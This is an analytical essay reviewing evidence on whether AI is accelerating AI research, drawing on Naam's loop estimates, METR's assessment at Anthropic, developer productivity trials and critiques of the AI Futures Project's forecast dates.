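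Some critics think recent progress shows how much chips matter. According to *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), sceptics of METR's report on Anthropic noted that the company's spending on compute seemed to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR had concluded that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but outsiders can't fully check this.

Data could hold AI back as well. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) explains that AI can make its own training material where a computer can check the answers. AlphaZero, for example, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. Coding and much of AI research allow something similar. For work that is hard to check, AI may first need new methods that let it learn from far fewer examples. The data limit is therefore a better argument against AI quickly mastering everything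 than against AI improving its own software.

### Naam's estimate of the loop

Naam tried to measure the strength of the feedback in September 2026. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, a guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion, he concluded that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

Naam starts with OpenAI's results from using agents. Its use of tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, rose 124-fold per researcher, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. More of the gain is lost in turning research into better models, because longer training and longer thinking both have steeply diminishing returns. Naam combines these losses into a rough estimate of how much further improvement an improvement in AI produces. He calls the estimate tentative and says people should update it as better data appear.

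A loop that just sustains itself has a strength of 1, so each improvement leads to another of the same percentage. A loop five to ten times weaker has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, a 10 percent improvement leads to another of 2 percent, then 0.4 percent, and so on, for a total of about 12.5 percent. AI would be helping to improve AI, but most of the progress would still have to come from people.

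OpenAI's figures seem to support such a low number. If the number of experiments rises as a fixed power of the tokens used, that power is about 0.1, so doubling the tokens brings only 7 percent more experiments. Doubling the experiments would take about 1,200 times as many tokens.

But the same figures are compatible with no diminishing returns. Suppose AI initially did half a percent as much work as the human staff. If its work then grew 124-fold, it would do 62 percent as much as the staff. Total work would rise from 1.005 to 1.62 times the staff's work, which matches the 1.6-fold increase OpenAI reported. Each token would be as useful as the last, and the gain would look small only because AI started from almost nothing and people still did most of the work.

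Neither reading is reliable, because tokens are a poor measure of research. A careless agent can use many tokens on a trivial task. OpenAI's researchers also had more computing power by the end of the period, and that, rather than AI, may explain some of the extra experiments. If so, the loop is weaker than either calculation suggests.

For its later report *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. Someone willing to lose 40 percent of the team must think the agents make the remaining 60 percent at least as productive as the full team would be without them, a gain of about 1.7-fold. This estimate is close to the rise in experiments and far from the rise in tokens, but it rests on the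 opinions of staff at a company that sells the agents.

The same report weakens but doesn't overturn Naam's premise that AI can manage only short research tasks without help. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that take four to eight. People still had to rescue or redo most of that work, so agents often waited for people in the loop Naam measured. Estimates of r such as Chan and colleagues' are for a loop without people, which is one reason they are so much higher.

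Naam doesn't think removing people would be enough. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, a sequel published in October, he argues that adding agents makes work faster but does much less to make harder problems solvable. In the larger experiments he reviews, the gains grow with the logarithm of the number of agents or more slowly. If they grow with the logarithm, going from 1,000 agents to a million adds only as much as going from one to 1,000. Returns like that couldn't keep up if each doubling in software efficiency took a fixed percentage more research than the last. Naam therefore rejects Chan and colleagues' assumption that doubling the workforce speeds up progress 2.6-fold.

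But his evidence is about groups of agents working on the same problem, and an AI company has thousands. Agents working on separate problems don't get in each other's way until the promising ones run out. AI researchers would also be faster than human ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that one working at ten times human speed, day and night, would do about fifty times as much in a week as a person. A researcher who works fifty times faster can learn from each result before starting on the next idea, which fifty researchers working side by side can't do. Patel also thinks that AI research, like mathematics, contains many discoveries that need persistence and wide reading more than a conceptual breakthrough, whereas Naam expects that an explosion would need breakthroughs.

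The next few doublings in the use of agents should show whether the low returns Naam found are permanent. If the power of 0.1 is right, doubling the tokens again will produce roughly 7 percent more experiments. If AI started from almost nothing and its returns haven't diminished, the same doubling will produce roughly 38 percent more, provided there are enough chips to run them.

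## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After 11 weeks with the company's internal data, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was the main reason. But in a 2025 trial, experienced programmers took longer with AI than without it. And when Epoch AI tested models on its own research tasks in November 2026, none could do any of them to the standard it expects of staff.

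### Inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to records that outsiders almost never see. The records covered unreleased models' test scores, the computing power used in training, the efficiency of algorithms, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Markus Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from these records and did not try the unreleased models itself. Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

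METR's evaluators did not expect to find a clear acceleration, because they thought diminishing returns would hold progress back unless some input to the research grew remarkably fast. After seeing the data, most of those on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and some of the team disagreed with the conclusion.

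"Well-specified" tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program or another model can grade. Anthropic's models may have improved less on work where people have to decide what the task is.

### The benchmark trend

Outsiders can see one main piece of the evidence, a chart of test scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, much as an exam board compares students who sat different papers. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

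The result depends heavily on three models that Anthropic has not released. They finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Their scores continue the steeper trend, which makes it less plausible that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old rate. The public models alone could support that explanation.

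Some AI researchers had foreseen that outsiders would lose access to the leading models. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the AI systems that are best at coding and research for their own use. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers disagreed about what would follow, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The company researchers had better information but also more reason to believe in their own products.

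The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 understates how uncertain the trend is because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on how difficult the hardest test questions are assumed to be. If they are only slightly harder than the questions older models could answer, answering them is a small improvement, and the recent rise shrinks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about difficulty, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

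*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Ben Lorica, 2026) reports that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The estimate from Anthropic's models alone may be higher because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, or because it had tuned its earlier models less closely to the tests than they had. Ord also arrived at 1.4, using a different method, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who presents a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He noted that Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that larger runs usually bring a jump in ability that doesn't repeat. After he allowed for that jump, the trend was only 1.4 times as steep as before.

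Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that the evaluators had more important reasons for their conclusion, and that the scores were only the main one Anthropic let them publish. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check the comparison with other companies. He expected to cast doubt on the result but was convinced by it.

### The public index

Epoch AI's public version of the index allows a rough check. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a score of 154 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which led the index on its release in November 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 a year later. That 20-point gain is about 1.4 times the trend, but the uncertainty in Gemini's score alone means the ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.6.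 The comparison also uses only two models, and ending it at a new record tends to overstate the rate of progress.

The leading models as a group have therefore sped up less than Anthropic's own, which fits the idea that Anthropic was partly catching up. Anthropic's model now holds the record, so the company can no longer gain by catching up. If its pace stays at twice the old level for another year, the catch-up explanation will look much weaker.

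The index had also accelerated once before, in April 2024, when its best score began to rise about 90 percent faster, according to Epoch AI. Companies developed reasoning models such as o1 at roughly the same time. AI agents could do very little AI research then, so almost all of that acceleration came from a new method people had devised. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and also improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other curves fitted the data nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate.

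So the pace of AI progress can nearly double without AI speeding up AI research. After the change in 2024, the best score rose at a roughly constant rate for about two years.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

Anthropic used more computing power to train its models every year, including before October 2025, and that growth helped produce the old trend. Training compute would have had to grow considerably faster than before to make the trend twice as steep. METR, which saw the company's figures, is confident that no such change caused the acceleration. This is consistent with Ord's argument, because one large training run can raise a score without changing compute's long-term growth rate.

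The acceleration could also have other causes, including new staff, new data or an important discovery. One researcher told the evaluators that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration. The evaluators' best guess was about 80 percent.

That percentage is AI's share of the increase in pace. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and everything else for 0.2. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the pace actually rose only to 1.4, the same calculation gives about 1.3, the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for 2026. Whether the finding should have surprised him therefore depends largely on which analysis of the scores is correct.

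The case for AI as the main cause rests partly on timing. Rodriguez notes that the steeper trend began at about the time Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. A hiring spree or a single discovery would have had trouble sustaining the trend for a year. Staff also said that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to program. One researcher said the company was now finding promising directions because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

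According to Anthropic's own figures, by August Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none at the start of the year. But the speed-up came mainly from people working with AI. Chan and Huamani report that the evaluators understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training.

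METR also looked for bottlenecks likely to stop further progress within a year, such as a shortage of data, of computing power for training or experiments, or of better algorithms left to find. It saw no significant ones, but the evaluators were not confident in this finding because they had changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they learned more.

### What Anthropic redacted

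METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks and much of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure, saying this was confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR could still state its conclusions and describe what was missing, but it acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

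Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said many of the conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

Even after reading everything, the evaluators were unsure how to fit the evidence together, and Anthropic's researchers were just as uncertain. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR lists reasons it could be wrong in either direction. It may have overstated the acceleration by giving too little weight to causes other than AI, to the index's focus on tasks that are easy to grade, or to signs that Anthropic had been unusually slow before late 2025. It may instead have underestimated the acceleration, because some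 growth rates seemed to have risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated what models can do. For instance, AI's scores on mathematics tests hardly accelerated in the year when AI began to solve famous open problems.

### The company's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that doubles the company's rate of progress. The company had promised stronger security and closer monitoring of its AI development by the time it reached that threshold. In August 2026, it said in a risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

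A private version of Anthropic's Risk Report was less definite than the public one. From its figures, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold and that the public report had understated the acceleration.

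On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold applies whether the company has observed such a speed-up or only expects one.

The statement is therefore partly a forecast, and it doesn't independently confirm that progress has doubled. The law gives companies a reason to be careful about what they tell investors, which makes the filing more credible than a chief executive's remark on a podcast, but it also gives them a reason to disclose every risk they can foresee. The dispute over whether the figure had reached 2 in July means little as a question of measurement, because data that allow anything from 1.5 to 2.8 can't distinguish 1.97 from 2.

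### Twelve times faster at a desk

Anthropic's staff give a much larger figure for their own work. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model in October said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. They voted with emojis, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

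Surveys like this had already attracted criticism. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what question Anthropic had put to its staff in an earlier survey and how long they had spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) had found that another Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, broad questions and framing. METR also knew from its own research how badly people judge AI's effect on their work.

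In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut completion time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. In fact, they took 19 percent longer when they could use AI.

METR then ran a larger trial with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now finished tasks in 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits in 4 percent less. Neither result was clearly different from no effect. But by then, between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI would probably have helped a lot on these tasks, so METR thought the trial understated the benefit and began redesigning the experiment.

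The first trial used AI that is now nearly two years old, so it is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's staff in October 2026. But it shows that people can badly misjudge their own speed. Its developers thought they were working about 1.25 times as fast with AI but were working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by about 50%. If Anthropic's staff make the same proportional error, their true gain is about eightfold instead of twelvefold. An error that size can't explain why the company as a whole has become only twice as fast.

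Most of the gap probably comes from the parts of research that don't depend on how fast staff work. Suppose half the time between having an idea and knowing whether it works is spent on staff work, and the other half on waiting for training runs. If AI makes staff 12 times as fast at their half, the whole process becomes only 1.85 times as fast, and if it makes them 24 times as fast, 1.92 times. Another doubling of the speedup reported in polls could therefore barely change the pace of progress, unless AI also reduces the waiting.

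Measures of code output raise the same difficulty. Anthropic reported that each contributor now merges eight times as much code a day into the company's software as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents must then be making individual researchers more than twice as productive, although others at METR disagree. Part of his argument is that if coding took half of a researcher's time and every useful line required a fixed amount of other work, even instant code could only double the researcher's code output. An eightfold rise suggests that researchers have found ways to use code in place of other work.

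But the extra code may be worth less than the old code. If a team tests eight times as many ideas but finds good ones about as often as before, most of the new code only rules out ideas that nobody would previously have bothered to test. That is useful, but much less so than an eightfold gain in research.

### Who chooses the experiments?

If waiting for experiments limits the pace of AI research, AI could help most by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research problems. Human and AI researchers designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so differences in programming skill mattered little. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by 24 human experts.

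The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, the best model in December 2025 was about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts. Apart from METR's, this is probably the most important result for the Singularity thesis, because many sceptics had expected humans to stay better at choosing experiments for longer. If the result holds in a real laboratory, a shortage of chips would slow an intelligence explosion less than the critics think.

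People still chose which problems *TasteVal* included and how to measure success. Researchers at a company also have to decide which problems deserve months of work, and they often learn whether they chose well too late to use the result for practice.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and staff graded the results by hand against the standard they would expect of a colleague. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

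Models can average 82 percent without a single pass. A report that is 82 percent as good as it should be still saves a person a good deal of work, but somebody has to find and fix the weak parts. An organisation using such models would work faster but still need its staff, which is close to what the evaluators found at Anthropic.

The 17-point gap between two models with almost the same ECI score suggests that a single score such as AECI can rise without an equal improvement in open-ended work.

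### Sixteen minutes and a doubled pace

Naam's finding that OpenAI's agents could manage only about sixteen minutes of real work with 80 percent reliability seems to contradict METR's most directly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he attributes the difference to how evaluators build their tests. A benchmark needs tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, so it tends to leave out messy ones. METR's *Notes* report, for example, that about half of the AI agents' code changes that passed the automatic checks in SWE-bench Verified would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. Timothy Lee (2026) points to another weakness in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks half the time, but the margin of error ran from 5 hours to 66 because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test.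 By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still reported that public models were improving fast and that their improvement was becoming harder to measure.

Naam's criticism of the benchmarks is largely right, and anyone who uses them to predict when AI could run a laboratory alone should take it seriously. It is a weaker objection to the finding about Anthropic. Naam used hardly any data from Anthropic, which hasn't published records as detailed as OpenAI's, so he and METR were studying different laboratories. They were also measuring different things. A company can work much faster with agents that fail most of the time if it can easily tell which attempts succeeded. If an agent has a 30 percent chance of making an experiment work, ten independent attempts have a 97 percent chance of at least one success. That agent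 would fall short of Naam's 80 percent reliability threshold, but its users would very likely still get a working experiment.

Running many agents at once doesn't help where success is hard or slow to recognise. If it takes a year to find out whether a research programme is worth a year's work, ten agents can't settle the question sooner. AI could therefore be doubling the pace of research today and still be far from working alone. An intelligence explosion would probably require agents to get much better at the kind of work that Naam and Epoch AI examined.

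### One doubling, or the first of several?

When the ECI rises by a given number of points, the length of task a model can handle tends to grow by a fixed percentage, so a constant yearly gain in points corresponds roughly to a steady rate of growth in task length. If the index began to climb twice as fast, the growth rate would be higher but still steady. Task lengths that used to double every six months would double every three, and could keep doing so for as long as the conditions lasted.

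An intelligence explosion requires the pace of progress to keep rising, from twice the old pace to four times, then eight. The table shows four possible courses for the year after October 2026, assuming Anthropic's pace at the start of that year was exactly twice the old one. The figures are months of progress at the old pace.

| What happens to the pace | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter | Whole year |
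|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls back to the old level | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Stays at twice the old level | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Doubles over the year | 6.6 | 7.8 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 35 |
| Doubles every six months | 7.2 | 10.1 | 14.3 | 20.3 | 52 |

After three months, a pace that will double over the year would have produced only about two and a half weeks more progress than one that has levelled off. Over the full year, the two would average 2.9 and 2 times the old speed, respectively. A measurement as imprecise as METR's in October could barely distinguish even those averages, and the same limit applies to the early stages of any explosion. The fastest course would be obvious by the summer of 2027, though.

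Another doubling would be stronger evidence for an explosion, but it could also have a more limited cause. Suppose, as a simplification, that AI does its share of research tasks instantly and people do the rest. The present speed-up of 1.7 would then mean that AI was doing about 40 percent of the work. If AI improved only enough to take on 70 percent, research would move about 3.3 times as fast as it originally did. That source of acceleration runs out when no tasks remain for people. What happens afterwards depends on whether better AI finds further improvements faster than they get harder to find.

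The scores will therefore be more informative alongside a record of how much of the research AI does. If AI's share rises from a quarter to most of the work while the pace stays at twice the old level, something else is holding progress back, probably the time experiments take. That would count against the thesis. The same flat pace would be much weaker evidence against it if people were still doing most of the research at the end of 2027.

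Observers should also look at each company's revenue separately, because combined growth can speed up when a faster-growing company becomes a larger share of the total. Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined rate rose because Anthropic made up more of the total. Even if each company had grown at the same rate every year, the total would have accelerated until its growth rate approached Anthropic's. A capability index that tracks whichever company is ahead can also accelerate without any company speeding up, if a faster-improving company takes the lead.

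If generation times kept getting shorter, that would be a more direct sign. Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report them. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training within about four months of one another, but their development may have overlapped, so the July model may have contributed little to the one that followed in August or September. To measure the loop, an evaluator would need to know when Anthropic's staff began using each model and how much of the work on its successor they did with it.

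## Are the forecast dates given with too much confidence?

Forecasters estimate the date of an intelligence explosion by measuring a few trends, deciding how far each one has to go, and turning the result into a year. A date such as 2027 or 2045 can look precise even when most of what went into it is opinion. The AI Futures Project publishes its workings in unusual detail, so its dates are useful for checking how much rests on opinion.

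### From task lengths to a date

The group's current model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), has three stages:

1. Coding. The forecasters extend the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task AI can handle. They decide how long a task AI must handle before a company could replace all its programmers, which tells them how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Then they estimate when a company will have that much, allowing for growth in computing power and staff and for AI's own help.
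2. Research judgement. An Automated Coder can run any experiment but may not know which ones are worth running. The model estimates how long AI takes to match the best human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments, and so become a Superhuman AI Researcher.
3. Takeoff. AI now does all the research. If only its judgement is improving, progress accelerates when a tenfold gain in software efficiency multiplies research effort by more than the accumulated research had to grow to produce that gain.

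Running the model many times with different settings gives a spread of dates. With Lifland's median settings, judgement alone doesn't cause an explosion, because each doubling of AI's contribution takes 20 percent longer than the last. In 38 percent of his simulations, however, each doubling takes less time than the last.

The forecasters say that they took only some of the settings from data and that "the rest are intuitive guesses". These are the most important settings:

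| Setting | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|
| Length of task an Automated Coder must handle | Opinion; for a similar milestone in 2025, one forecaster chose 1.5 months and another 10 years |
| How much easier each doubling of task length is than the last | Mostly intuition, with some weight on past data |
| How much better the best researcher's judgement is than the median researcher's | Mostly surveys of other people's opinions |
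| How quickly AI's judgement improves | Comparison with other skills in which AI has already overtaken people |
| Future growth in computing power and staff | Current trends, with an assumed slowdown |

In *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland tells the podcast host Daniel Filan (2026) that his intuition is that an AI has to learn many new skills to go from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, but would need few to go from a hundred-year project to a 500-year one. He also expects AI to become better than people at tasks of every length, at which point its time horizon would be infinite. A trend that reaches infinity has to bend upwards, but this argument doesn't show when the bend begins.

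The date depends heavily on that bend. In December 2025, Kokotajlo calculated that a steady exponential trend would move his date for an Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. If he also assumed that time horizons would keep doubling every four months, as they had recently, the date was 2030.

The forecasters then adjust the model's forecast. With Lifland's settings, the model gave late 2030, and he moved the date to mid-2032, mainly because he expected the model to contain mistakes nobody had found. He had done the same with the previous model, and that model did turn out to contain some.

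By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had added two other ways to date an Automated Coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo guessed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain over their normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. If programmers were only 1.04 times as fast, which he considered roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

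All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the same few people chose the settings for all three. They admit they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of a simplified version of the speed-up method before he chose his settings for it. Brendan Halstead thought the combined model was overconfident. He lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent, and by January 2035 from nearly 90 to 80 percent.

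### A curve with its date built in

The most thorough criticism of the original forecasts is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), in which the pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist titotal examined the code behind the scenario's date for a superhuman coder. The forecasters gave roughly 40 percent of the weight to a super-exponential curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon took 10 percent less time than the one before.

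If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

t = (T/α) × (1 − (1 − α)^n)

However large n becomes, t never exceeds T/α. The forecasters set T to 4.5 months and α to 0.1, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. That figure doesn't depend on AI's starting ability or on the ability it needs to reach.

Suppose AI in early 2025 could handle only tasks of up to 15 billionths of a second, instead of the 15 minutes the forecasters assumed. The table shows how many months each curve would then take to reach the two forecasters' thresholds for a superhuman coder, counting a working year as 2,000 hours and excluding any help from AI.

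| Starting time horizon | Threshold | Super-exponential curve | Steady exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 29 | 45 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 37 | 73 |
| 15 billionths of a second | 1.5 months | 45 | 206 |
| 15 billionths of a second | 10 years | 45 | 234 |

Making AI 60 billion times worse at the start delays a superhuman coder by more than 13 years on the steady curve, but by only 8 to 15 months on the super-exponential one.

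The Reddit user mambo-12345 tried the same change in the forecasters' full simulation. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035 because the simulation also gave weight to steady curves, whose arrival dates do shift with the starting point. The criticism therefore applies to the most likely date more than to the forecast as a whole.

The model's estimate of how much AI had sped up research since 2022 was also far higher than the 3 to 30 percent that one of its own forecasters had given. A graph that the group shared as its prediction didn't come from the model. As a more general warning, titotal drew six curves, each of which arguably fits the data if one accepts the reasons for ignoring some of the points. On these curves, a superhuman coder is anywhere from less than a year to ten years away, or never arrives.

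Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph was misleading and dropped one of their arguments for the super-exponential curve. But they still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and said that even someone who ruled out the curve but accepted the rest of the model should give this more than a 10 percent chance. They also argued that forecasters have to include important factors even when no good data exist. Their other argument, that nobody had published a better model, supports using theirs but doesn't show that its dates are reliable.

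*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a forecasting model should match past data, and finds titotal too strict in places. That seems fair for some of the graphs, but it answers less well the test that starts the trend at 15 billionths of a second. A forecast based on a trend should change a great deal when the trend starts 60 billion times lower.

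The group first let the rate at which doublings shorten vary between simulations. Lifland told Filan that he had originally chosen 10 percent for this rate because it seemed roughly reasonable. In December 2025 the group replaced the whole model, which moved the date for a superhuman coder about five years later with Lifland's settings. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, software improved twice as fast forever, even though ideas get harder to find.

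Results from 2026 suggest that this mistake caused more of the forecast's error than the choice of curve. From a time horizon of 15 minutes in February 2025, the super-exponential curve without help from AI reaches 2.9 hours by April 2026, and the steady one reaches 2.2 hours. METR estimated 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was released that month. With the assumed help from AI, one forecaster's median settings had put the time horizon at 1.5 working months, or about 250 hours, by mid-2026. The two curves without AI's help are still too close for one result to show which is right.

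The scenario was set in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's own median when the group started writing in early 2024. The detailed timelines model came later, so its calculations did not produce the date. Lifland says that by then, moving the story to another year would have taken a lot of work.

### Asking the experts

Surveying thousands of researchers is one way to avoid relying on a few forecasters. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. They asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022.

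ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so the experts had good reason to change their minds. The difference between two questions in the same survey is harder to excuse. When the researchers asked about the automation of every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116, which is 69 years later. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every job.

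The AI Futures Project notes that the answers also changed a great deal depending on whether the survey asked how likely a milestone was by a given year or by what year it would reach a given probability. People with a settled view of the date would give much the same answer either way.

| Survey | Milestone | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Machines can do almost every human task | 2060 |
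| 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| 2022 | Every occupation | 2164 |
| 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |
| 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work, if it happens this century | 2050 |

The 2019 figure comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022). That survey also included some researchers who had answered an earlier one, and their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for the change to be statistically significant, but it shows that experts' dates could also move later.

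The 2026 figure comes from a different panel and isn't directly comparable. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts between 20 April and 11 May when most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. Including the 20 percent chance that it doesn't moves the even-odds date to roughly 2057. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, gave 2047, also assuming it happens before 2100.

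The panel also predicted how METR's time horizon at 80 percent reliability would grow. The published record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos. The record had risen in under three weeks by most of the amount the experts expected over eight months.

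An earlier round of forecasts was further off. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one set of the problems, a result the median expert had expected to take about five years. Later scores could be lower because the test's questions change over time.

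Most AI researchers spend their time building systems rather than forecasting AI progress, and many probably work out a date only when they answer a survey. We therefore can't conclude from these surveys that the AI Futures Project's dates are wrong by twenty years.

### The case for decades

The better sceptical forecasts come from people who have explained their reasons. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel. He has graded them every January since and plans to continue until 2050. For many predictions he gives the earliest date he thinks possible, such as 2048 for a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog.

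Brooks's best argument is that a demonstration is a poor guide to when a technology will be in everyday use. Ernst Dickmanns's team in Germany had a van driving itself on an empty motorway in the 1980s, yet driverless taxis still operate in only some cities. Engineers spent the decades in between working on rare situations that a demonstration can leave out. If AI research has as many difficult cases as driving does, an AI that can do 90 percent of it may still be far from doing all of it.

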